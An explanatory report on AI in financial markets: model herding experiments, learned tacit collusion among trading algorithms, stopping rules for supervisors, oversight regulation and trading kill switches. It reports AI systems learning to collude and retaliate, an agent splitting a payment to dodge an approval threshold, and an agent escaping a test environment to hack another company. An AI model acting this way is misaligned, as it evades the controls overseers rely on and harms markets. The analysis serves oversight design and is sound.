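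The simulations leave out much of a real market. Each run included only one type of investor, so the simulations do not show how learning systems and language models interact. The researchers tested only one language model, and each copy decided once, without learning from earlier rounds. Commercial trading systems are also far more complex than the simulated Q-learning investors.

### Whether language models follow the crowd

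Traders can also act alike because they ignore their own information and copy each other. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, tested language models on a task that 32 finance professionals had done in a 2009 experiment by Cipriani and Guarino. An asset is worth either 0 or 100, and its price starts at 50. Each trader receives a private signal, white for a high value or blue for a low one, which is right 70% of the time. The trader also sees the price and the earlier trades, and says whether they would buy, sell or do nothing for each colour. One trader's decision then takes effect and the price adjusts.

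Hansen and Lee counted a decision as rational if the trader would buy on white and sell on blue, and as herding if the trader would follow the majority of earlier trades whichever colour came up. In one version of the experiment, everyone knows that there is news about the asset. The price then fully reflects earlier trades, and following the signal is always profitable. In the other version, there is only a 15% chance of news, and the market maker does not know whether there is any. The price adjusts too slowly, so copying earlier traders can be profitable.

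The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro. The table gives their average results from slides that Hansen and Lee (2026) presented in June.

| | Finance professionals | Language models | Models with guidance on maximising profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| News certain: followed the signal | 45.7% | 61.0% | – |
| News certain: herded | 4.9% | 0% | – |
| News uncertain: followed the signal | 50.9% | 97.4% | 18.7% |
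| News uncertain: herded | 6.2% | 0% | 47.4% |

With ordinary instructions, the models never herded. When they ignored their signals, they traded against the crowd. But the models differed widely. When news was certain, Llama 3 followed its signal in 98% of decisions, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Nova Pro did so in fewer than 40%, less often than the professionals. In most of their other decisions, these two models acted on one colour of signal and did nothing on the other.

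The models avoided herding partly because they mistakenly neglected the information in earlier trades. In one case, earlier traders had bought four times and sold once, and the price stood at 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used only the signal's 70% accuracy, valuing the asset at 70 after a white signal and 30 after a blue one. With the earlier trades included, the correct values were 96 and 83, so it should have bought in either case. Across all four models, only about a tenth of the written explanations mentioned the market trend or earlier trades.

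When the researchers then gave the models guidance on making the most profitable decision, the models herded in 47% of decisions. Their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency, but payoffs also varied about twice as much. Hansen and Lee treat this guidance as a stand-in for the tuning that financial firms would probably do. If so, the finding that language models do not herd applies mainly to unmodified models, which no trading firm would use.

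In another test, the models followed their signals in 98.5% of decisions when green meant a high value and red a low one, but in 50.8% when the meanings were swapped. In a quarter of decisions with the swapped colours, the models would have bought on the bad signal and sold on the good one. They had picked up the human association of green with good and red with bad from their training data. Firms that use the same model share this kind of weakness even if each firm writes its own instructions.

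The experiment cannot show whether AI will make markets more uniform, because each trader's signal is drawn separately. If 100 firms gave one model the same news report, it could recommend selling to all of them, and this would not be herding in Hansen and Lee's sense. The four models also date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may give more weight to other traders' actions without special guidance.

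If a firm's system herds, the supervisor would see it buying because others were buying and the price had not yet caught up. In the second version of the experiment, that reasoning is correct and profitable, so overriding the system would cost the firm money.

### Coordination without communication

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found that trading algorithms can learn to hold back together and earn more than they would in competition. They simulated speculators that have private information about an asset's value and each learn how to trade. Yang (2025), who discussed the paper at a workshop, describes the speculators as Q-learning algorithms in a repeated version of Albert Kyle's trading model. In that model, other investors trade for reasons unrelated to the asset's value, and a market maker sets the price after seeing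 only the total of all orders. A speculator who buys heavily pushes up the price and reveals information, so some caution is normal. Dou and colleagues tested whether the algorithms would be more cautious than competing traders would be.

In a simplified example, two speculators know that a share is worth £1.20 more than its price, and every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price they both pay by 1p.

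| Shares the two buy | Rise in price | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 and 30,000 | 60p | £18,000 and £18,000 |
| 40,000 and 40,000 | 80p | £16,000 and £16,000 |
| 45,000 and 30,000 | 75p | £20,250 and £13,500 |

The two buyers earn the most together if each buys 30,000 shares, but either one could then gain £2,250 by buying 45,000. Competition leads both to buy 40,000, where neither can gain by changing its order alone. Dou and colleagues identified two ways algorithms can learn to stay below the competitive level.

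**Price triggers.** The two speculators can see the price but not each other's orders. Suppose both have learned to buy 40,000 shares a day for several days whenever the price rises more than usual. A speculator that buys 45,000 gains £2,250 that day but loses £2,000 on each day of the response, so it loses money overall if the response lasts two days or more. This works only if an unusual price is good evidence that somebody has bought more. Dou and colleagues found price triggers when there was little random trading to distort the price and when many investors traded without responding to information.

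**Biased learning.** In other conditions, the algorithms traded cautiously because they gave up on large orders too early, which the researchers call over-pruning. Suppose an algorithm places a large order on a day when other investors push up the price, and it makes a loss. It lowers its estimate of what large orders earn and stops placing them, so it never learns that they are usually profitable. A small order on the same day would have lost less, so the algorithm keeps placing small orders. If every speculator learns this way, they all end up trading cautiously without threatening or watching each other. In an earlier version, Dou and colleagues reported that this bias persists even when prices are highly efficient, and called the result artificial stupidity.

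Biased learning resembles the hot stove effect in the ECB study, because in both cases algorithms abandon a good option after bad luck. In the ECB study, however, this harmed the investors. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the "win-win" for coordinating traders with the "lose-lose" of investors who all rush to redeem. Whether abandoning a good option raises or lowers the algorithms' joint profit depends on the market.

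Holding back makes prices less informative (in the example, the price rises by half of the £1.20 instead of two-thirds) and reduces liquidity, but it does not cause a crash by itself. Later work bears more directly on financial instability. According to Aldridge and Krawciw, two follow-up papers from 2026 found that learning algorithms can sometimes ride a price bubble together, and that algorithms able to plan ahead can create bubbles and profit from them when many other investors chase rising prices.

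Aaron Brown argued in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025) that "collusion" is the wrong word, because it means a secret agreement and the researchers rule out any agreement, communication or intent. His objection matters for the law, since a prosecutor would have no agreement to prove, but less for market stability, because prices carry less information whatever the behaviour is called.

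It is less certain how quickly algorithms could learn this outside a simulation. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) studied two simulated firms that set product prices with a newer kind of reinforcement learning. Their algorithms could reach high joint prices within 50,000 periods, which is about 14 hours at one decision a second but well over a century at one a day. In 36% of simulations, the algorithms had learned to punish a one-period price cut enough to make it unprofitable. Setting product prices is simpler than trading, where the asset's value keeps changing and many more participants affect the price.

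A supervisor at one of the speculators would see steady profits, modest orders and no contact with competitors. Reviewing the system's instructions would not help, because nobody told it to limit its trading. With price triggers, the supervisor might notice the system trading more aggressively for a while after an unusual price. Biased learning would show up only if the firm deliberately tested larger orders. A firm that did this could earn more by trading more, so biased learning might not last when competitors experiment. Under price triggers, the same experiment would set off retaliation by the other speculators' systems.

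### Which designs and instructions matter

The same change can make one kind of system act more alike and leave another unaffected.

| Condition | Q-learning systems | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has identical information | All switched at the same point | Split when several choices were defensible |
| A small chance of losing everything | Redeemed together, even from sound funds | Hardly changed |
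| Each has its own imperfect information | Some redeemed and some stayed | Used one rule but acted on their own signals |
| A goal of maximising profit | Learned to hold back together in repeated trading | Herded in 47% of decisions when given guidance |

In the ECB study, one of the two main experiments, the language models reasoned at length about what other participants would do. In the other, by Hansen and Lee, they mostly ignored other participants. The prompts probably explain much of this difference. The payoff formula in the ECB prompt included the number of other investors redeeming, so a model could hardly answer without considering them. Hansen and Lee's models had to infer that earlier trades carried information.

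A firm's instructions to its AI system are at least as important as its choice of model. *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) found that language models in a simulated stock market kept consistently to the strategies they were given, so firms that give different models the same strategy could still get similar trades. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* describes an experiment in which language models acting as sellers colluded more when they could communicate. Instructions about oversight and urgency also changed their behaviour, and some models colluded more readily than others.

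Central banks have begun to study these effects in a more realistic setting. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, announced Project Logos in June 2026 with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The project will place language-model agents in a simulated market as portfolio managers and compare them with managers that follow fixed rules. A BIS poster on *Project Logos* lists the project's questions, including what drives agents to make the same choices, whether they amplify stress and how interventions change their behaviour. BIS's project page, *Project Logos* (2026), described the work as ongoing in June and gave no results.

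## When a person should be able to step in

A supervisor may see nothing wrong with a system that is acting in step with its competitors' systems, and may even be right to let it run. Putting a person in charge is therefore not enough to make a system safe. The person must be able to see signs of a problem and have time to step in while a loss can still be prevented. Otherwise, an automatic limit works better.

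### Matching the control to the decision

The table compares the conditions that suit human approval, human supervision and automatic limits.

| | Human approval | Human supervision | Automatic limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | The decision can wait minutes or days | Losses build up over several minutes or more | Losses build up in seconds |
| Reversibility | Nobody can undo the action | Staff can undo or offset most errors | Works for both, if staff can define the error in advance |
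| Size | A few large decisions | Many small ones with a total that a person can follow | Single actions and running totals |
| Novelty | Unfamiliar cases | Mostly routine, with occasional surprises | Only errors that someone foresaw |
| What the person can see | The case and the evidence behind it | Prices, totals and alerts | Nothing at the time |

Some automated decisions happen too fast for a person to review them first. A loan officer has time to read an application before the bank replies, but no one could read an order that a program sends and cancels within a millisecond.

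The size of a payment matters because reviews cost money. Suppose an agent makes £500 payments, one in 1,000 of them is wrong, and a reviewer catches half of the mistakes. If the bank never recovers a wrong payment, each review saves 25p on average. A two-minute review costs £1 if the reviewer is paid £30 an hour, so the bank loses money by reviewing these payments. With the same error rate, a review saves more than it costs, on average, once the payment is above £2,000.

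This calculation fails when many errors happen at once. If a bad software update makes every payment wrong, a £2,000 approval threshold catches none of them, but an automatic limit on the hourly total would cap the loss.

People handle new situations better than AI does, but only if they can see the evidence. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) points out that a language model that has to explain a decision will produce a plausible account, which has no necessary connection with how it reached the decision. A trader who reads only the agent's reasons for selling a share is therefore checking whether they sound right. To find out that the agent has confused two companies with similar names, the trader has to open the news article it relied on.

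### The stopping rule

Supervisors rarely know for certain that a system is faulty, so they have to decide whether a suspicion is strong enough to justify stopping it. Let p be the probability of a fault, C the cost of a needless stop, and L the further loss if a faulty system keeps running.

| | The system has a fault (probability p) | The system works properly (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
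| Stop | No further loss | C |
| Run on | L | No loss |

Stopping costs (1 − p)C on average and running on costs pL. Stopping is the cheaper choice when:

pL > (1 − p)C

Adding pC to both sides gives p(C + L) > C, so the supervisor should stop the system when:

p > C/(C + L)

Suppose a needless stop costs a firm $2 million in missed trades and a fault would cost it another $50 million. The supervisor should stop the system once the chance of a fault reaches 2/52, or about 4%, even though the system is probably working. At exactly this threshold, 25 out of 26 stops are needless, but the firm still does better than by waiting for stronger evidence.

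The fault might also cause $150 million of losses at other firms, for example by pushing down the price of shares they hold. L would then be $200 million, and the threshold would drop to 2/202, or about 1%. A firm that counts only its own loss will therefore stop too late. If the probability of a fault is 2%, letting the system run costs the firm an average of $1 million and stopping it costs $1.96 million, so the firm lets it run. But letting it run costs all the firms together an average of $4 million. Economists call a cost that falls on others an externality. A regulator can correct for it by requiring firms to stop sooner or by making them pay for the harm.

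Stopping an AI system needlessly can also hurt other firms. Suppose a market maker switches off a healthy system, and other investors lose $6 million because they have one fewer buyer.

| Whose costs count | C | L | Stop when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's own | $2 million | $50 million | 3.8% |
| Plus other firms' losses from a fault | $2 million | $200 million | 1.0% |
| Plus other firms' losses from a needless stop | $8 million | $200 million | 3.8% |

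In the last row the threshold returns to its starting value, because C and L have both grown fourfold. A rule that made every firm stop at the slightest doubt could therefore do harm, especially if it applied to market makers during a crash.

L covers only losses that a stop can still prevent, so it shrinks as a faulty system finishes its work. Even when the fault is real, a stop can cause losses of its own, for example by leaving the firm with shares it had planned to hedge (offset with another trade). The formula leaves these losses out, so the supervisor should subtract them from L.

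A partial stop needs less evidence than a full one. If slowing the system to a tenth of its speed costs $0.2 million when nothing is wrong and prevents $45 million of the loss when something is, slowing it is worthwhile once p, the probability that something is wrong, exceeds 0.2/45.2, or about 0.4%. A firm that can only switch its system on or off has to wait for stronger evidence.

### Estimating the probability of a fault

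In practice, p, the probability of a fault, is usually estimated from an alarm, and it can be low even when the alarm is good. Suppose a system develops a serious fault on one trading day in 1,000, and the alarm sounds on 90% of the days with a fault and 5% of the others. Over 10,000 days, it sounds on nine of the 10 days with a fault and about 500 days without one. When the alarm sounds, p is therefore about 9 in 509, or 1.8%.

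A firm that counts only its own losses would ignore this alarm, because the 1.8% probability of a fault is below its threshold of 3.8%. If it also counts other firms' losses from a fault, it should stop every time the alarm sounds. If engineers cut false alarms from 5% to 1% of ordinary days, the probability that an alarm signals a fault rises to about 8%, and the firm should stop even if it counts only its own losses.

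These figures depend on knowing how often the system fails. A firm that installed an agent last month has no record of this, and a firm that changes its agent's tools or instructions cannot rely on its old record. Both firms have to guess p. In this example, guessing too high is cheaper than guessing too low, because the loss from running on is much larger than the cost of a needless stop.

### What delay costs

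If a fault loses $10 million a minute, a person who takes five minutes to respond stops it only after it has cost $50 million. An automatic limit that responds within a second holds the loss to about $170,000. Even an expert who always decides correctly cannot close this gap, because most of the five minutes goes on noticing and diagnosing the problem.

The same arithmetic shows when a supervisor can afford to investigate before stopping. Suppose a check takes t minutes and settles whether there is a fault. If the system loses r dollars a minute while faulty, checking first costs prt on average. Stopping immediately costs (1 − p)C. Checking first is cheaper when:

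t < (1 − p)C/(pr)

The supervisor can spend longer checking when the suspicion is weaker. With C at $2 million and r at $10 million a minute, the supervisor can spend up to 108 seconds if p is 10%. If p is 50%, the limit is 12 seconds, which is barely enough time to open the right screen.

A firm can let an automatic limit pause the system and have a person decide whether to restart it. The loss stops growing during the pause, so the person has time to investigate. However, this leads to more needless pauses, because a busy day can trigger a simple limit just as a fault can. Whoever sets the limit has to accept some of these, because a limit loose enough never to stop a healthy system will probably also let a faulty one run for too long.

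Stopping a system works less well when the stop is itself dangerous. A bank that pauses its payments system to investigate an alarm may leave customers unable to pay rent or wages, and the harm grows the longer the pause lasts.

### Who counts as qualified

A person is qualified to oversee a system only if they meet four conditions.

To step in competently, a person needs to understand both the business and the AI system. A trader who doesn't understand the system may mistake a data error for a clever trade, while an engineer who doesn't understand the market may mistake a clever trade for a data error.

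To step in, a person needs to see what the system is doing, what it is relying on and how much it has already done. Suppliers often hold part of this information. Reed and colleagues describe a chain in which the developer knows a model's weaknesses but not how a bank will use it, and the bank may not know those weaknesses. Legal 500 reports that 81% of firms in the latest Bank of England and FCA survey relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts for the highly material systems they bought from outside.

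A supervisor needs the authority to stop the system without asking anyone, and assurance that the firm will not punish them for a reasonable stop that proves needless. If 25 out of 26 stops at the stopping rule's threshold are needless, a supervisor whose bonus shrinks after each one will soon wait until they are nearly certain before stopping the system.

A person should be able to step in when there is time to notice a problem, decide what to do and act before most of the avoidable loss has happened. Staff must also be free to respond, because a supervisor who watches 30 systems may respond quickly to one alarm but far too slowly to five at once.

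To step in, a person needs information, authority and time. A night-shift clerk who sees an alarm but has to phone a manager lacks authority, and it may be too late to act by the time the manager answers. A chief executive has the authority but seldom the information. A firm can test all three conditions together by injecting a fault into a practice version of the system, without warning, and timing the response. Experiments and past failures help to show how well people perform when these conditions are met.

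Even a well-qualified supervisor could not estimate the $150 million in the example, because it depends on what other firms hold and how much they have borrowed.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains the most detailed legal duties of human oversight. Article 14 requires companies that develop high-risk systems to design each one so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and to stop the system safely with a stop button or something similar. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer.

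Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems, such as banks, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk to people's health, safety or rights. A bank can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules already in financial law.

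The two articles cover competence, information and authority fairly directly, but time only implicitly. A stop button does little good if the loss is complete before anyone can press it, but the Act sets no response time.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes only two that are specific to finance:

- assessing the creditworthiness of individuals or giving them a credit score, except where the system's purpose is to detect financial fraud
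- assessing risk and setting prices for individuals' life and health insurance

Loans to companies, trading, portfolio management and ordinary payments are not on the list, because the Act's purpose is to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Article 14 can therefore cover an agent that refuses someone a £5,000 loan, but not one that sells £500 million of shares. Separate financial rules cover automated trading.

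The high-risk duties do not apply yet either. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses. The National Law Review reported the change in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Lenders already using a system when the duties start will generally not have to comply until its design changes significantly.

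Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed to it. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

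SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued before the EU's Court of Justice that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. In 2023 the court held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The ruling closed a gap in the EU's rules on automated decisions, so a lender cannot avoid them by having an employee copy the score into a decision.

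The UK relaxed its rules on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations have more freedom to make significant decisions automatically, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about such decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if no person had meaningful involvement in it, so a formal approval given without thought does not count as involvement.

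These rights mostly help after a decision has been made, and only one person at a time. An applicant can ask a bank to reconsider a refusal, but no individual can use them to stop a system that is refusing thousands of people or selling shares into a falling market.

### Senior managers in the UK

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act's rules on human oversight. Its financial regulators rely mainly on general rules that hold firms and named people responsible for results. Under the Senior Managers Regime, each senior manager has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in an area the manager is responsible for, the regulator can penalise the manager for not taking the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position.

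The Mills Review, *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), found that no firm wanted to change this model, although many were working out how to comply with it as they automated more. Regulators have kept to the same approach. Legal 500 reports that Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, told a parliamentary committee in October 2026 that the regulator was not asking for new powers over AI for now. Later that month, four UK regulators, including the FCA, said that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the organisation deploying it. In November, Hall, an outgoing member of the Financial Policy Committee, argued that delegating to an agent whose aims may differ from one's own is an old problem. He called for good governance, transparency and agents that comply with existing regulations, but did not call for new regulations.

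The regime gives a manager strong reasons to insist on limits, tests and a working stop procedure before launch. Its weak point is the word "reasonably". Reed and colleagues argue that regulation assumes the people in charge can foresee and control risks, and that AI agents undermine both assumptions. An agent may use tools or other agents that nobody at the bank considered, and the manager could then truthfully say that nobody could have predicted what it did. Reed and colleagues would keep the firm primarily responsible but also give duties to the suppliers that shape the risk.

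A regulator can fairly reply to such a manager that nobody needs to foresee the particular error to know that an agent could make one, and that a cap on the agent's total spending works whatever the cause. The manager's defence is more convincing when the harm comes from interactions between many firms' agents, which no single manager controls.

### The Financial Stability Board's practices

The FSB gives the most specific international advice. It published 12 recommended practices, which are not binding, in draft in June 2026 and in final form on 15 October. The FSB's June draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), describes them as a menu of options for firms to apply in proportion to their size and the risk. The tenth practice concerns human oversight, and the draft lists six forms of it.

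| FSB's term | What people do | Example in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Approve every decision | Health insurance claims |
| AI in the loop | Respond to alerts that an AI system raises | An agent that hands over when its accuracy drops |
| Human on the loop | Step in periodically or when necessary | A chatbot with a frustrated customer |
| Human in command | Decide how much autonomy a system has and set its boundaries | AI agents |
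| Kill switch | Halt the system or reduce what it can do | Trading algorithms |
| Contestability | Reconsider a decision after an appeal | Refused loans |

The draft suggests that a person approve every decision where accuracy matters more than speed. The kill switch it describes can move a system from autonomous to human operation in steps, which makes a needless stop less disruptive.

According to the draft, oversight is meaningful only if people have enough "ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". It recommends rewarding staff for the quality of their oversight decisions and having people who did not build a system monitor it. Firms should also record when staff override a system and look for patterns. A reviewer who approves every recommendation unchanged may have stopped thinking, and an agent that reviewers constantly overrule may be pursuing the wrong aim. Neither pattern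 proves a problem. For example, a careful reviewer would also approve almost everything from a very good agent. A firm can tell careful reviewers from careless ones by inserting a few recommendations it knows are wrong.

For agents that move money, the draft suggests blocking direct access to payment systems, recording every transaction, and optionally requiring a second approver for large ones. It also recommends that firms define forbidden actions and watch for agents that use data or tools their task doesn't require.

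The final version is firmer about agents. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must request approval, and that more intensive oversight will be critical for higher-risk uses. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), a Greek account of the changes, adds that the intensity of oversight should also depend on how autonomous, complex and explainable the system is.

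The FSB also dropped the draft's suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees". The comparison could mislead supervisors. After watching an employee do 1,000 tasks well, a manager can reasonably trust them with a slightly different one, but an agent with the same record may interpret the next goal in a way no employee would.

### Singapore and the United States

Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), issued its guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The parts on board and management oversight and on risk-management systems take effect in October 2027, and the controls over each system's life cycle take effect in October 2028.

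Simmons & Simmons' *MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026) lists human oversight among the life-cycle controls in the November 2025 draft. If the final version still lists it there, firms have until October 2028 to put human oversight in place. Breaching MAS guidelines is not in itself an offence, but MAS can consider a breach when it judges how well a firm manages risk.

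The United States has moved the other way. From 2011, banks followed detailed guidance on model risk, the risk of loss when a model is wrong or staff misuse it. The guidance called for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people with the competence, incentives and influence to get a model changed. On 17 April 2026 the three federal banking regulators replaced this guidance. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that the regulators also withdrew older guidance on credit-scoring models.

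The regulators expect the revised guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets, according to the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026). KPMG notes that the regulators will criticise a bank only when poor risk management is linked to unsafe practices or a breach of the law, not just for departing from the guidance.

The new guidance leaves out generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", in the words of the OCC, one of the three regulators. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell stresses that banks' general duties to manage risk still apply to these systems. But these duties do not specify when a person must approve an agent's action or how quickly someone must be able to stop it. In April the regulators planned to request information on banks' use of such systems, a step that usually comes well before any new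 guidance.

### Whether a person should approve everything

None of these rules requires a person to approve every action by an AI agent, though there is a serious case for requiring it. Approval can prevent a loss completely, and it makes responsibility easier to trace because someone agreed to each action. Rules that require approval only for risky actions depend on the firm recognising those actions in advance, which is hardest with agents that choose their own methods. An agent that needs approval above £10,000 might split a £50,000 payment into six smaller ones because that completes the task. CNA notes that policymakers' concern about such workarounds grew after an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment in July 2026 and hacked another AI company.

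Requiring a person to approve every sale would also slow agents down across the whole market. A cascade that could run in seconds might then take hours, which would give lenders and regulators time to respond.

In her speech *Agents of change* on 30 June, Breeden (2026) said that human review of all agent actions was unlikely to be realistic. She was discussing agents that trade and agents that shop and pay for consumers. She said existing rules were not written with autonomous agents in mind, and that more sophisticated ways of governing them and assigning responsibility may be needed. She did not set out a calculation, but a simple one supports her. If each review takes two minutes, an agent that makes 10,000 payments an hour would need about 333 people reviewing without a break, which would cost the bank more than doing without the agent.

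Supporters of universal approval could reply that a bank should do without any agent whose actions people can't approve in time. That is reasonable for some uses, but it has drawbacks. An agent that blocks suspected fraud helps only if it acts before the money leaves, and one that cuts a fund's risk in a falling market may do more harm by waiting. Tired reviewers are also likely to approve almost anything. Reed and colleagues warn of this kind of rubber-stamping, which would leave a named person responsible for decisions that nobody had really made.

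Breeden did not argue against requiring approval for selected actions, and her argument is weaker there. The FSB's triggers are an attempt to select those actions, but whether they work depends on how firms write them. A trigger based only on the value of each payment would miss the £50,000 that the agent splits into six payments. A better set would also cover the total paid to one recipient in a day, payments that the bank cannot recall, tasks outside the agent's original scope, and the first uses of a new tool. Automatic limits on the actions that need no approval could then cap the losses from an unforeseen error before a person has to review it.

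## How a firm stops an automated trading system

Many of these limits already exist in trading because regulators required them for fixed algorithms years before AI agents appeared. The table lists a firm's controls in sequence, from the tests before a system's release to the sale of any holdings it leaves behind.

| Control | Who or what acts | How fast | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Engineers, and a manager who approves the release | Days or weeks | The live system differs from the one they tested |
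| Pre-trade limits | Software, on every order | A fraction of a second | A limit is too loose, or covers single orders but not their total |
| Message and loss limits | Software, on running totals | About a second | Losses appear later than the error |
| Live monitoring | Software raises alerts, staff respond | Seconds for the alert, minutes for the response | Staff miss the alert or cannot find the cause |
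| The firm's kill switch | Usually a person | About a second after the decision | Nobody decides, or the system keeps sending new orders |
| Cut-off from outside | A broker, exchange or clearing house | Seconds if automatic, minutes if staff phone the firm first | Outsiders cannot tell an error from a large trade the firm wants |
| Unwinding | Traders | Hours or days | The firm's own trades move the price against it |

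### The rules behind the controls

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), usually known as RTS 6, sets the EU's detailed rules for firms that trade by algorithm. The UK kept these rules after leaving the EU. They require specific controls, including a kill switch. A firm must also have enough staff who understand its algorithms and strategies and know how to test and monitor them, and its risk and compliance staff must have the authority to challenge traders.

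In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010 for brokers with direct access to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a ruling against a broker that broke the rule, sets out the requirements. A broker's controls must prevent orders with the wrong price or size, duplicate orders, and orders that would take a customer or the broker past a preset financial limit. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. The rule asks for controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks, which leaves more of the design to the broker than RTS 6 does.

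Under EU rules, a firm is trading by algorithm if a computer chooses an order's price, timing or quantity, even if a trader must approve the order before it goes out. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national market regulators, explains this in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). A system that only suggests trades falls outside the rules, provided that no algorithm then carries them out. The briefing is not binding, but it sets out what national regulators should look for.

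### Tests and limits before the market

RTS 6 requires firms to test their algorithms away from the live system and to check that staff can switch them off in a stressed market. A person chosen by senior management must authorise each release. Before the release, the firm must set limits on how many securities the new algorithm may trade, on how many exchanges, and how large its orders and positions may become. Once a year, the firm must show that its systems can handle twice the busiest message traffic of the previous six months.

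Test results apply only to the version that engineers tested. ESMA suggests that firms consider retesting after any change that could alter an algorithm's behaviour, such as retraining a machine-learning component or replacing a data feed. It also warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large change that nobody has tested.

Once the system is live, pre-trade limits check every order. RTS 6 requires five kinds:

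- a price collar, which rejects orders too far from the current price
- a maximum value for an order
- a maximum volume, such as a number of shares
- a maximum number of messages to the exchange in a given time
- a throttle, which disables a strategy after a set number of repetitions until a member of staff re-enables it

Firms distinguish between hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and soft blocks, which warn the trader but let the order through if the trader confirms it. ESMA does not count a limit as a hard block if the trading desk can override it, and says traders must not be able to evade a hard block by splitting a large order into small ones. For soft blocks, ESMA recommends requiring a deliberate action from the trader, such as retyping the order details.

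When a program splits a large order into pieces, a firm needs to limit the total traded as well as the size of each piece. For example, a program might have an order to sell 400,000 shares in pieces of 2,000, with a limit of 5,000 shares on each piece. If it fails to record how much it has sold, it could keep selling past 400,000 because every piece is within the limit. A check on the running total would stop it after the 200th piece. ESMA therefore expects firms to check the original order, each piece and the total.

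Some firms also shut a strategy down automatically when its losses reach a set amount. This can happen too late, because a faulty system may build a large position before it shows a loss. If a program buys so much of a share that it pushes the price up, the position can even appear profitable until the firm tries to sell it. A limit on position size would stop the program sooner.

### Live monitoring and the kill switch

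RTS 6 requires both the trader in charge of an algorithm and an independent risk team to monitor its trading in real time. ESMA does not consider the head of the trading desk independent, and says an IT team lacks the power to challenge a trader. The monitoring software must raise an alert within five seconds of something going wrong. A system that loses $10 million a minute would lose about $830,000 in that time. Staff must then act as soon as possible, but the rules set no deadline.

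RTS 6 requires a firm to have a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange it uses. The firm must also know which algorithm, trader or client is behind each order, so that it can stop one system without stopping the rest. Compliance staff must either have access to the switch or be able to reach someone who does at all times.

A trading program may send new orders milliseconds after staff cancel its existing ones, so staff also have to block new orders or switch the program off. The regulation covers this separately, in its rules on testing.

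According to ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), a firm with several trading systems can use a combination of switches and procedures as its kill switch, as long as one decision is enough to withdraw all its orders, or any group of them, at once. Procedures take longer than pressing a button and depend on staff knowing them. Someone must also decide to use the kill switch, weighing the cost of a needless stop against the loss from letting the system keep trading.

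### Cut-off by a broker, exchange or clearing house

Many funds trade through a broker's connection to the exchange, an arrangement called direct electronic access. The broker must apply its own pre-trade limits to these orders, separate from the fund's, and ESMA insists that only the broker may set or change them. The broker's limits can therefore still block a fund's orders when the fund's own controls have failed.

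An exchange can cancel a firm's orders and disconnect it. EU rules for exchanges, known as RTS 7, require this ability, for example for when a firm's own systems have failed and it asks for help. The last place a firm can be stopped is the clearing house, which stands between buyer and seller after a trade and guarantees payment. Its members, mostly large banks and brokers, guarantee their clients' trades. A member that loses confidence in a client can refuse to guarantee any more trades, which in practice stops the client from trading.

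None of these outsiders knows what the firm meant to do. A sudden rush of sell orders may come from a fault or from a fund meeting a margin call. Each outsider may also see only part of the trading. A fund that uses four brokers, each with a £50 million limit, could build a £200 million position without exceeding any broker's limit.

### Why cancelling orders does not remove a position

An order is an offer to trade, which the firm can withdraw until someone accepts it. A position is what the firm owns or owes from its trades. The kill switch cancels only orders, so it could not reverse the mistaken sale of 120,000 of the retailer's shares. If an algorithm has sold shares that the firm did not own (a short position), the firm has to buy them back at whatever the market price is by then.

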